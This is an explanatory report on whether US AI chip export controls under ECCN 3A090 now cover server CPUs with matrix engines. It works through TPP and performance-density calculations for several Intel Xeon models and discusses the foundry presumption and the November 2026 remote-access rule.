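# Will faster matrix units bring general-purpose CPUs under AI chip export controls?

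## What do the AI chip export rules measure, and why do CPUs now score on it?

US export controls on AI chips require companies to get a government licence before shipping certain powerful processors to certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the controls, designed them for AI accelerators, chiefly the graphics processing units (GPUs) used in AI data centres. Whether a chip needs a licence depends mostly on how many operations it could perform each second, the length of the numbers it operates on, and how much silicon it uses. Central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run ordinary servers, once scored far too low for the limits to matter. Newer server CPUs contain hardware for multiplying matrices, the kind of work the limits measure, and their scores have risen steeply.

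### Licences, and why the limits exist

An export licence is official permission for a shipment that the regulations otherwise forbid. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), explains that BIS has long treated "export" as covering hardware shipped abroad, software code transferred abroad and software offered for download outside the country. A licence can also be required after a product has left the United States, when a buyer sends it to another country or passes it to someone else in the same country.

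The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists controlled products by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and advanced computing chips come under ECCN 3A090. The entry gives a technical description, the destinations that require a licence, and the exceptions under which a company can ship without one. BIS reviews applications under a published policy, which can range from a presumption of approval to a presumption of denial. Its mission statement, printed in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), combines national security with "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". Those aims can conflict, since a control on a widely sold product reduces American firms' sales.

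The entry for AI chips dates from October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous military systems, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and track its own citizens. The new rule therefore required a licence to export such chips to China, and BIS would presume denial for most applications.

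A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained why it restricts chips by performance and not simply by buyer. It pointed to China's policy of military-civil fusion, which makes it hard for an exporter to tell which sales will have only civilian uses. An exporter can apply a performance limit without knowing this, but the limit also covers every buyer, including those with no military connection.

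The first version of the limits combined a chip's processing performance with its interconnect bandwidth, the speed of its connections to other chips. BIS then learned that some chips outside those limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. In October 2023 it dropped interconnect bandwidth as a criterion (National Law Review, 2023) and added a measure of performance per unit of silicon. It also extended the licence requirement beyond China and Macau to other destinations where it saw a risk of diversion.

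The list of destinations that require a licence has kept changing. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, but never enforced it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, formally withdrew it. (That document uses "super intelligence", or SI, where older rules use "artificial intelligence".) Exporters now need licences for the groups of countries covered in 2023 and for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered companies there. None of the main changes listed in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, alters the performance limits for a single chip.

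### Total processing performance

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). The full definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprints the whole of 3A090:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units on the chip**

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) the chip can perform each second, in trillions. A MAC is one multiplication followed by one addition, D = A × B + C. Chip makers conventionally count a MAC as two operations. The 2 in the formula follows that convention, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the figure on a datasheet. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication.

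Nvidia lists the peak speed of its A100, a data-centre GPU, as 624 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, or 312 trillion multiply-accumulates (MACs) per second.

TPP = 2 × 312 × 8 = 624 × 8 = 4,992

The A100 also performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 is again 4,992. The formula includes the bit length because hardware of this kind typically does twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, and multiplying by the length cancels the difference. When the results differ, the highest one counts, so a manufacturer cannot choose the figure for the A100's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which runs at 19.5 trillion operations per second and would give a TPP of only 624.

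NVIDIA also advertises 1,248 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the same chip, but that number assumes sparsity, a technique that skips zeros in the data. BIS instead uses the speed for dense matrices, in which the chip processes every entry.

TPP is a theoretical maximum. BIS bases it on the highest speed the manufacturer claims for the chip, regardless of how much of that speed a real program reaches.

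### Performance density and the table of limits

A limit on TPP alone has an obvious weakness, because a buyer could order a larger number of smaller chips and end up with the same computing power. BIS added performance density in 2023 to close off that route:

**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres**

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, and one packaged chip may contain several. The applicable area is the combined area of all the logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon and are used in modern processes. NVIDIA gives the area of the A100's die as 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04.

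If Nvidia had cut the A100 design in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496 on 413 square millimetres, and its density would still be 6.04. A limit on density therefore still applies to smaller chips of the same design, even though their TPP is lower.

The two measures combine into four tests, and a chip that meets any one of them falls within the limits.

| Paragraph of ECCN 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
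|---|---|---|
| a (stricter controls) | 4,800 or more | any |
| a (stricter controls) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b (lighter controls) | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| b (lighter controls) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

The A100 meets both tests in paragraph a, by about 4 per cent on TPP and 2 per cent on density. A chip with half the A100's area and TPP would still come under paragraph a, as would one with a third, at a TPP of 1,664. One with a quarter would meet none of the tests, because its TPP of 1,248 is below 1,600, the minimum at any density.

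In the middle of the table, die area can decide whether a chip needs a licence. A chip with a TPP of exactly 2,400 reaches the 1.6 density threshold only if its applicable area is 1,500 square millimetres or less. A chip with the same TPP and a larger area needs no licence under 3A090. CPUs devote much of their area to things other than bulk arithmetic, so their density tends to be low for their TPP. Above a TPP of 4,800, area makes no difference.

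Among data-centre chips, only those under paragraph b qualify for License Exception NAC (Notified Advanced Computing), which BIS created in 2023. To use it for China, a company notifies BIS before the first shipment, and BIS and other agencies have 25 days to review the notice. If they do not object, the company can ship the chips without a full licence, though not to military users.

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are outside both paragraphs if their TPP is below 4,800. BIS said it wanted to keep the limits from applying to more and more of these chips, so it had already foreseen that ordinary products, at least gaming and consumer hardware, would improve enough to reach the limits. Server CPUs are data-centre products, but whether the wording of 3A090 covers them at all is a legal question separate from their scores.

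TPP has since become a general unit of computing power in the rules. Under the November 2026 changes, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 2,400 A100s) to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

### Why CPUs contain matrix engines

A CPU has a modest number of complex cores. Each core can run its own program, even one that branches often and requests data unpredictably, so CPUs are well suited to operating systems, databases and web servers. A GPU has many simple arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different data at the same time. The A100 has 6,912 of these units in 108 groups, according to *The A100 Datacenter GPU and Ampere Architecture*, while an Intel server CPU released a few years later had 56 cores. These numbers give an idea of how different the designs are, but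 they aren't directly comparable because each CPU core contains many arithmetic units of its own.

GPUs suit AI work because most of it is matrix multiplication. A layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and produces another list. To get one output, the processor multiplies every input by a stored weight and adds up the products. Each multiply-and-add is one MAC. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so it needs a million MACs for every item that passes through. Processing a batch of items together means multiplying one matrix by another. Large models have many layers, most of them far bigger than this.

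CPUs have long had vector units, which speed up repetitive arithmetic by applying one instruction to a whole row of numbers. In recent Intel processors, the row is 512 bits long and holds 64 numbers of 8 bits each, so one instruction multiplies 64 pairs. A core with two such units can perform 128 multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) per clock cycle.

A matrix engine works on blocks of numbers instead of rows. For example, a single instruction can multiply a 16-by-64 block by a 64-by-16 block. The result has 256 entries, each the sum of 64 products, so the instruction performs 16,384 MACs. The two blocks together contain 2,048 numbers, and the engine uses each one 16 times after loading it once. A vector unit working through pairs reuses each number far less. Because of this reuse, designers can add many more multipliers without supplying each one with new data every cycle.

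Intel's version is Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), which Intel (2022) introduced in its fourth-generation Xeon server processors. Each core has eight one-kilobyte stores called tiles, with a multiplication unit attached to them. WikiChip Fuse's *The x86 Advanced Matrix Extension (AMX) Brings Matrix Operations* describes how a program sets the tile sizes once, then loads and multiplies one block after another.

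Many companies design chips that use Arm's processor architecture, which has a Scalable Matrix Extension (SME). An SME instruction multiplies every number in one row by every number in another and adds the products to a two-dimensional array inside the processor. The second version, SME2, adds instructions that handle several rows at once. The speed of either version depends on the company that designs the chip.

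Intel's *Performance Index* (2026) lists AMX at eight times the 8-bit MACs per cycle of the vector unit in the same core, and Intel measured a speed-up of about 7.8 times in a small test on pre-production hardware. Real programs do not always gain this much. When the engineering firm Fixstars compared AMX with the older vector instructions, AMX was 11.7 times faster on a single core but only twice as fast on 112 cores, which the firm attributed to clock speeds and how well the software was optimised. The smaller gain on 112 cores makes no difference under the export rules, because TPP counts the theoretical peak of every core.

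### Fixed limits, growing scores

For a CPU that does its fastest arithmetic in its matrix engines, the TPP formula comes down to a simple product:

**TPP = 2 × MACs per cycle per core × number of cores × clock speed × bit length**

with the clock speed in trillions of cycles per second. Every factor counts in full, so a chip with twice the cores and twice the matrix throughput per core has four times the TPP.

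Core counts and throughput per core have both been growing. The top Xeon models that Intel compares had 28 cores in the first two generations, 40 in the third and 56 in the fourth. The fourth generation also added AMX, a matrix engine. With 1.4 times the cores and eight times the 8-bit throughput per core, its peak at equal clock speed is 11.2 times the third generation's. An increase that large happens only when a matrix engine is first added, but later generations can still add cores or enlarge the engine.

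The limits are fixed numbers, with no schedule for raising them. The 4,800 figure dates from October 2022 and the rest of the table from October 2023. BIS said in 2023 that it would keep the controls under review and that limits of this kind might need revisiting over time. If BIS leaves them unchanged, general-purpose server CPUs could eventually need the same licences as the AI accelerators for which it wrote the rules. How soon that could happen depends on how close today's CPUs are to the limits and how fast the next ones improve.

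## Do the current rules apply to general-purpose processors?

As worded, ECCN 3A090 probably applies to general-purpose processors. BIS defined the entry by how much arithmetic a chip can do and wrote no express exemption for CPUs. But it left CPUs out of a list of example chips in the notes, and it does not appear to have explained publicly whether it meant anything by the omission.

### The wording of 3A090

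Paragraphs a and b both begin with "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units". An integrated circuit is a chip, and a CPU core is a digital processing unit in any ordinary sense. Because TPP covers every processing unit on the chip, a CPU maker can't exclude the matrix engines from the calculation because customers buy the chip for other work.

The doubt comes from Note 3, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the chips that 3A090 covers but does not mention CPUs. In the text that BIS printed in February 2025, these chips "include" GPUs, tensor and neural processors, in-memory processors, vision and text processors, co-processors and accelerators, adaptive processors, programmable logic chips, and application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips designed for one purpose.

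General-purpose processors appear in a weaker entry, 3A991.p. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide to the October 2022 rule, BIS created 3A991.p at the same time as 3A090. It covers chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second, or that exchange data with other chips at 150 gigabytes per second or more. Only anti-terrorism controls apply to these chips, and the rule's new licence requirement for China did not cover them. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes that BIS names CPUs in 3A991.p and updated both entries together in 2023. CSET infers that BIS either did not intend to control CPUs under 3A090 or did not expect them to reach its limits for some years.

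The legal result depends on whether the list in Note 3 is complete. If it is, a CPU is outside 3A090 however high its TPP. If BIS was only giving examples, CPUs are not exempt just because the list leaves them out.

Some evidence supports reading the list as complete. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told companies in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it wanted the controls to be as focused as possible, and leaving out general-purpose processors would fit that aim. Note 4 is more direct evidence because it refers to chips "excluded from ECCN 3A090 under Note 2 or 3". Note 2 contains an express exclusion, but Note 3 contains only the list, so it could exclude a chip only by omitting it. A lawyer for a CPU maker could cite this wording, but it may be a mistake, since BIS added a new Note 1 in January 2025 and cross-references easily go wrong when the notes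 around them change.

The list seems more likely to be a set of examples. "Include" normally introduces examples, and BIS ends Note 3 with a reference to more examples in another entry. BIS also made other exclusions from 3A090 explicit. It wrote in Note 2 that paragraphs a and b "do not apply" to certain chips, and it wrote a similar exception into paragraph c for packages that combine memory with a processor. It would probably have written one for general-purpose processors too if it had meant to exempt such a widely sold class of chips.

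The contrast with 3A991.p is also weaker evidence than it looks. That entry is for chips not specified elsewhere on the control list, so a CPU can belong there at a low score and under 3A090 at a high one. Its limit is very low, too. Eight trillion 8-bit operations per second is a TPP of 64, while no chip comes under paragraph a or b with a TPP below 1,600. Take a 40-core CPU with no matrix engine, whose vector units perform 128 MACs per core per cycle at 2.5 GHz:

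2 × 128 × 40 × 2.5 billion = 25.6 trillion operations per second

That is more than three times the limit in 3A991.p, but it amounts to a TPP of only about 205. BIS had a practical reason to name CPUs in 3A991.p in 2022 and much less reason to consider them in 3A090.

CSET concludes that the regulation as written requires a licence for a CPU over the limits, whatever BIS intended, and lists several server CPUs that already appear to exceed them. This is the better reading of the text, though CSET is a research centre and its view doesn't bind BIS or a court.

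BIS has published later guidance on advanced chips, but apparently none on this point. Neither Intel nor AMD appears to have explained publicly how it applies 3A090 to its top server CPUs. BIS may have answered the question privately, since a company can ask it for a classification or an advisory opinion, and BIS says a statute restricts what it may disclose about licensing.

Even if the rules cover CPUs, it isn't obvious which clock speed to use when calculating TPP. GPU datasheets list the peak speed used in that calculation, but CPU datasheets rarely do, so an exporter has to choose between the base clock and a faster turbo clock. CSET uses the all-core turbo where a manufacturer advertises one, and has asked BIS to set a standard.

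### Data-centre use and die area

Note 2 excludes chips from 3A090 if they have a TPP below 4,800 and their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. Some CPUs meet these conditions, so they are outside the entry however one reads Note 3. For example, a desktop CPU with a TPP of 3,000 is excluded. If a later model reaches 5,000, it comes under paragraph a even though it is a desktop chip.

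Note 2 does not exempt server CPUs. Nor would it exempt a CPU that a cloud company designs for its own servers and never sells, because being designed for data centres is enough to rule out the exemption. Chips sold in both a server line and a workstation line are harder to classify. When an exporter wants to use License Exception NAC, BIS asks for a datasheet or other document showing how the maker designed and marketed the product. This suggests that BIS looks at the particular product as well as the silicon inside it, but a workstation model that shares its dies with a server model would still be hard to classify.

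For a data-centre CPU with a TPP between 1,600 and 4,800, the answer also depends on die area. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained how to count some of this area in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023). Exporters count each whole logic die, including its built-in fast memory (cache). This lowers the performance density of CPUs, which devote a lot of space to cache. In processors made of several smaller dies (chiplets), exporters apply the non-planar test to each one, and they count both dies when one logic die is stacked on another.

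Strangely, a CPU can come under these rules because part of it is made with an older process. Suppose a CPU has a TPP of 2,400, with 1,200 square millimetres of chiplets for its cores and another 400 for input and output. If all the chiplets have non-planar transistors, the density is 2,400 ÷ 1,600 = 1.5, and the CPU needs no licence under 3A090. If the manufacturer makes the input and output chiplets with an older, planar process, their area no longer counts. The density rises to 2,400 ÷ 1,200 = 2.0, and the CPU comes under paragraph b, although it is no faster.

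### What paragraphs a and b mean for a CPU

A server CPU that reaches the limits will usually come under paragraph b first, where License Exception NAC is available. But NAC is inconvenient for products sold as widely as CPUs. For a shipment to China, the exporter has to give BIS the model, its TPP and performance density, the quantity and value, the expected use and the names of the parties. Each notice can have only one end user, and a distributor cannot be a party to it. A company could therefore hardly use NAC to stock a Chinese distributor with CPUs that don't have buyers yet.

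The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also refuse confirmation. According to its FAQ, it considers the quantity, the buyer and the intended use as well as the chip's specifications. A confirmation covers only the exporter that filed the notice, so two companies selling the same CPU each need their own. BIS said it did not plan to publish a list of eligible chips. For the other countries covered in 2023 that were not under a US arms embargo, exporters could use NAC without notifying BIS, unless the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent company in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

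A server CPU moves into paragraph a at a TPP of 4,800 and loses access to NAC, so its exporter normally needs a full licence. A desktop CPU with the same score keeps NAC, because BIS makes it available to paragraph a chips that are not for data centres. In 2023 BIS adopted a presumption of denial for China, Macau and the other embargoed countries, and a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) attached conditions to some sales to China, including tests by an outside laboratory. For a CPU maker with Chinese customers, moving from paragraph b to paragraph a could matter more than entering paragraph b.

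The licence requirement covers shipments to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country, wherever they operate, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May. A seller would therefore need a licence to ship paragraph a CPUs to a Chinese cloud company's data centre in Ireland.

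### Servers that contain a controlled CPU

Most CPUs reach their final users inside servers, which can also be controlled. ECCN 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards containing a chip that meets the limits in 3A090. The test applies to each chip separately, so a server with two CPUs that each have a TPP of 1,500 is not a 4A090 computer, even though their combined TPP is 3,000. A server with a single CPU of TPP 2,500 is a 4A090 computer if that CPU's performance density is at least 1.6.

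Some servers also fit another entry on the control list, such as the one for encryption products. The October 2022 rule applied the China licence requirement to such products if they reached the 3A090 limits, but gave them no separate label. Companies complained that they could not tell which classification to use. In 2023 BIS added a paragraph ending in ".z" to nine entries. A product under a .z paragraph is subject to both the licence requirements of its original entry and those for advanced chips.

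This means exporters have to put ".z" at the start of the product description in the export filing, even for shipments worth less than 2,500 dollars. If the server falls under an encryption entry, it has to qualify for both licence exception NAC and the separate exception for encryption to ship without a licence.

The controls can also cover know-how. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2023 that it controls the technology needed to bring a computer up to the 3A090 limits, and that doing so could be as simple as inserting a card into a slot. Installing a controlled CPU in a motherboard appears to be a similar step.

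Under Note 4, a chip that the notes exclude from 3A090 does not make the server containing it a 4A090 or .z product. If BIS ruled that Note 3 excludes CPUs, the servers containing them would therefore also fall outside these controls, unless they also contained controlled GPUs.

### The foundry presumption

A CPU can also fall under 3A090 without anyone calculating its TPP. Many chip designers have no factories and send their designs to a foundry, which manufactures chips for other companies. A separate company may then package the finished dies. Neither the foundry nor the packaging company can always tell how fast the chip will be.

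The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had earlier told foundries to treat a product as suspicious if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory used in AI accelerators. In January 2025, BIS found this inadequate. It wrote that some chips with fewer transistors could reach the limits, and that a customer could have modest-looking dies packaged elsewhere into a more powerful product. Contracts could also prevent a foundry from examining the design.

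BIS therefore now requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centres. A chip counts as advanced if the manufacturer used a process of the 16/14-nanometre generation or newer, or non-planar transistors. This definition covers practically every new server CPU, with or without a matrix engine.

The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies, mainly when they ship chips to a designer or to one another. A distributor that resells a boxed CPU can classify it from its actual performance, and the presumption doesn't extend to finished servers. In the January 2025 rule, a foundry could overcome it in three ways:

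- A designer that BIS had approved or authorised could attest to the chip's TPP and performance density, showing that it was not a 3A090.a chip.
- The foundry could package the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and attest that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS had approved could do the packaging and attest to the same thing.

For chips without HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029 (the text gives no separate figure for 2028). CPUs should benefit from this, since CSET notes that very few contain HBM.

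A foundry can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die area by the most transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, a chip reaches 30 billion transistors with 300 square millimetres of silicon and 40 billion with 400. The estimate covers all the dies in the package, so a server CPU with many cores can easily exceed these figures. If the estimate is close to either figure, the foundry can use design software to get a more accurate count.

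For the largest American CPU designers, this adds little beyond paperwork. The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Intel, AMD, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia. Each can give its foundry the two performance figures, and a CPU in paragraph b passes because the presumption concerns only paragraph a. But if a server CPU had a TPP of 5,000, the figures would not clear it. Its designer would have to persuade the foundry that 3A090 does not cover CPUs at all, and the route through approved designers has no provision for that argument.

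Smaller designers have to meet more conditions. The January 2025 list did not include Arm, whose architecture many CPU designers use, or Tachyum, which is developing CPUs with large matrix engines. A designer that is not on the list can count as "authorised" if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of partner countries, has no parent company in China or another embargoed country, and provides information that the foundry passes on to BIS every quarter.

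The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had planned to tighten the conditions for authorised designer status in April 2026 by also requiring designers to have applied for approval. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. After that, an applicant keeps its authorised status for 180 days from the date it applied, so one that applies on the last day has until 29 June 2027 to get approval. BIS expected the extension to produce about 20 more approved designers.

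Chinese CPU designers are in a much worse position because BIS does not allow companies headquartered in China to become approved or authorised designers. Under the January 2025 rule, they had to rely on a low transistor count. If a foundry in Taiwan made a large CPU for a Chinese company, it had to treat the chip as a 3A090.a item, even if the CPU had no matrix engine and a TPP of 200. This is the clearest case of the AI chip controls restricting general-purpose processors, and the restriction does not depend on their matrix performance.

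The November 2026 rule narrowed the remaining routes. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects foundries and packaging companies working for designers that are neither approved nor authorised, and the remaining routes depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. 이 (2026) reported in the South Korean trade newspaper ETNews (*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*) that BIS had sharply cut back the route through approved packaging companies to stop Chinese firms from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. The article also described concern about the effect on Samsung's foundry business and on Korean packaging companies. A CPU start-up in one of the affected countries could face the same obstacle as an AI chip company, unless BIS approves it as a designer.

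### The November 2026 rule and large numbers of CPUs

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also covers rented computing power. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, as Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not have imported.

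A licence requirement now limits this. It covers chips going to data centres that provide such companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP. BIS will decide applications case by case. Morrison Foerster notes that the total can include several data centres if the operator has linked them to share work. The requirement also applies if an operator changes the use of its chips after delivery. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

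The number of CPUs needed to reach the total is 12,000,000 divided by the TPP of each one.

| TPP of each CPU | CPUs needed to reach 12,000,000 | Servers with two CPUs each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 7,500 | 3,750 |
| 2,400 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 3,200 | 3,750 | 1,875 |
| 4,800 | 2,500 | 1,250 |

The table assumes that the CPUs come under 3A090. For scores below 4,800, this also requires a high enough performance density. The new licence requirement covers only chips in paragraphs a and b, computers containing them, and related software and technology. If only those chips count towards the total, as seems likely, a CPU's contribution jumps from zero to its full TPP once it meets the thresholds in those paragraphs. Ten thousand CPUs with a TPP of 1,500 would contribute nothing, while ten thousand with a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 3.2 would contribute 16,000,000, enough to require a licence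 by themselves.

Controlled CPUs could also reduce the number of GPU servers that a data centre operator can provide to Chinese companies without passing the threshold. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the export regulations, carries an instruction for licence applicants to add together the TPP of every chip in a product. A server with eight A100s has a TPP of 39,936, so an operator could provide 300 such servers. If each server also had two controlled CPUs with a TPP of 2,400 each, its total would be 44,736 and the operator could provide only 268. The effect would be smaller with newer, faster GPUs.

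The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) aimed the rule at training and running advanced AI models, but based the threshold on the quantity of hardware. BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because it did not consider them the same kind of threat. Its summary of the rule mentions no similar exception for web hosting or databases. A cloud company renting out 6,000 controlled CPUs with a TPP of 2,400 for such work would exceed the threshold, even if none of its customers used the matrix engines.

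BIS put the licence requirement for the five added countries, including Singapore, in a section of the regulations that covered paragraph a chips in February 2025. A separate section covered paragraph b chips. This suggests that a paragraph b CPU can still be exported to a local company in Singapore without a licence, but a paragraph a CPU cannot.

The repeal of the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule makes less practical difference. On paper, the February 2025 text of 3A090 required a licence to send a chip covered by paragraph a anywhere in the world. Now a server CPU with a TPP of 5,000 could go to a French company in France without a licence. BIS kept a licence exception that lets companies outside the embargoed countries receive controlled chips to develop, produce or store such products, which should help firms that build servers.

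None of the main changes Morrison Foerster lists concerns CPUs. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and the law firm suggests companies consider commenting on the 12,000,000 threshold and the method of adding up TPP. CPU makers and cloud companies could ask in their comments whether general-purpose processors count.

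## How close are today's server CPUs to the limits?

Intel's largest server CPUs are already near or over the limits in ECCN 3A090. For several models, the result depends on which advertised clock speed is used in the calculation. Server CPUs without a matrix engine score much lower, even those with more cores.

### The score of a core with AMX

AMX performs up to 1,024 8-bit multiply-accumulates (MACs) per core per clock cycle. Intel gives the peak as 2,048 "multiply + accumulate operations", but it counts each MAC as two operations. Its figure for its older vector units shows this, since two 512-bit units perform 128 8-bit MACs per cycle and Intel lists them at 256 operations. Reading the 2,048 as MACs would double every score below.

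At 1 GHz, or one billion cycles per second, one core performs 2.048 trillion operations per second:

TPP = 2.048 × 8 = 16.384

At 16 bits, AMX performs 1,024 operations per cycle, which gives the same TPP. An independent source, OmoriYu's *Intel AMX (Advanced Matrix Extension) Explained (Introduction)* (2025), puts the 16-bit peak of one core at 3,482 billion operations per second, which is what this rate would give at 3.4 GHz.

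Intel published the 2,048 figure for its fourth-generation Xeons. The newer Xeon 6 extends AMX to one more 16-bit number format, which ServeTheHome calls a modest expansion. The calculations below assume the speed per cycle has stayed the same.

For a whole CPU, the formula is now very short:

**TPP = 16.384 × number of cores × clock speed in GHz**

Multiplying a CPU's core count by its clock speed gives its core-gigahertz, so a CPU with 64 cores at 2 GHz has 128. With AMX, a CPU needs about 146 core-gigahertz to reach a TPP of 2,400 and about 293 to reach 4,800.

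| Cores with AMX | Clock speed for a TPP of 2,400 | Clock speed for a TPP of 4,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.66 GHz | 7.32 GHz |
| 56 | 2.62 GHz | 5.23 GHz |
| 64 | 2.29 GHz | 4.58 GHz |
| 96 | 1.53 GHz | 3.05 GHz |
| 128 | 1.14 GHz | 2.29 GHz |

Large server CPUs mostly run at 2 to 4 GHz. At those speeds, a 64-core model can exceed a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400, and a 96-core model can exceed 4,800.

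### Two Xeons at different clock speeds

CPU makers advertise several speeds for the same chip. The base clock is the speed they guarantee under a sustained load. All-core turbo is the highest advertised speed with every core running, and maximum turbo is the highest speed that one or a few cores can reach.

The Xeon Platinum 8592+, Intel's top fifth-generation model at its launch in December 2023, has 64 cores, a base clock of 1.9 GHz and an all-core turbo of 2.9 GHz (Larabel 2023, *Intel Xeon Platinum 8592+ "Emerald Rapids" Linux Benchmarks*).

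Base clock: 16.384 × 64 × 1.9 = 1,992

All-core turbo: 16.384 × 64 × 2.9 = 3,041

TechPowerUp lists two dies of 763 square millimetres each for the 8592+, or 1,526 in total. Its performance density is therefore 1.31 at the base clock and 1.99 at all-core turbo. At the base clock, the chip is outside 3A090, because a chip with a TPP below 2,400 is covered only if its performance density is at least 3.2. At all-core turbo, it comes under paragraph b.

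The change happens at about 2.33 GHz. This is slightly above the 2.29 GHz in the table because a TPP of 2,400 on 1,526 square millimetres gives a density of 1.57, just short of the 1.6 threshold in paragraph b.

The Xeon 6980P, which Intel launched in September 2024, has twice as many cores. Supermicro's *CPU Information* lists it with 128 cores, a base clock of 2.0 GHz and an all-core turbo of 3.2 GHz.

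Base clock: 16.384 × 128 × 2.0 = 4,194

All-core turbo: 16.384 × 128 × 3.2 = 6,711

At all-core turbo, the 6980P falls well within paragraph a, regardless of its die area. At the base clock, it falls under paragraph b if its logic dies total 2,621 square millimetres or less.

Intel does not list die areas on its product pages. The Next Platform's *Intel Shoots “Granite Rapids” Xeon 6 Into The Datacenter* (2024) describes a package of three compute dies and two input/output dies. Intel makes the input/output dies on an older process, but their transistors are also non-planar, so the area of all five dies counts. A total of 2,000 square millimetres would give a performance density of 2.10 at the base clock, and 2,500 would give 1.68. The chip would fall outside paragraph b only if its dies had more than 1.7 times the area of those in the 8592+, which seems unlikely because Intel moved the cores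 to a denser process.

| CPU | Clock speed | TPP | Likely position under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon 8592+ (64 cores) | 1.9 GHz base | 1,992 | Outside |
| Xeon 8592+ | 2.9 GHz all-core turbo | 3,041 | Paragraph b |
| Xeon 6972P (96 cores) | 2.4 GHz base | 3,775 | Depends on die area |
| Xeon 6972P | 3.5 GHz all-core turbo | 5,505 | Paragraph a |
| Xeon 6979P (120 cores) | 2.1 GHz base | 4,129 | Paragraph b |
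| Xeon 6979P | 3.2 GHz all-core turbo | 6,291 | Paragraph a |
| Xeon 6980P (128 cores) | 2.0 GHz base | 4,194 | Paragraph b |
| Xeon 6980P | 3.2 GHz all-core turbo | 6,711 | Paragraph a |

Intel lets server owners run the 6972P at a base clock of 2.4 GHz with a 500-watt power limit or 2.0 GHz with a 400-watt limit. At 2.0 GHz its TPP is 3,146. If its logic dies total 2,200 square millimetres, its density is 1.43 at 2.0 GHz and 1.72 at 2.4 GHz. The chip would then be outside 3A090 at 2.0 GHz, under paragraph b at 2.4 GHz and under paragraph a at all-core turbo.

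### Which clock speed should count?

The Bureau of Industry and Security bases TPP on the "maximum value theoretically possible", but CPU makers mostly advertise clock speeds, with several for the same chip. Intel, for example, lists a base clock, an all-core turbo and a maximum turbo for the Xeon 6980E+.

The base clock is hard to reconcile with the word "maximum", since the chip should be able to exceed it most of the time. An exporter might still prefer the base clock because it is the only speed the manufacturer guarantees.

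Using maximum turbo for every core overstates what the chips can do, because the 8592+ and the 6980P can both reach 3.9 GHz, but not on all cores at once. It can still be defended on a literal reading, since TPP is a sum over processing units and each core can reach 3.9 GHz by itself. The totals would be 4,089 for the 8592+ and 8,179 for the 6980P, which would leave both chips in the same paragraphs as at all-core turbo.

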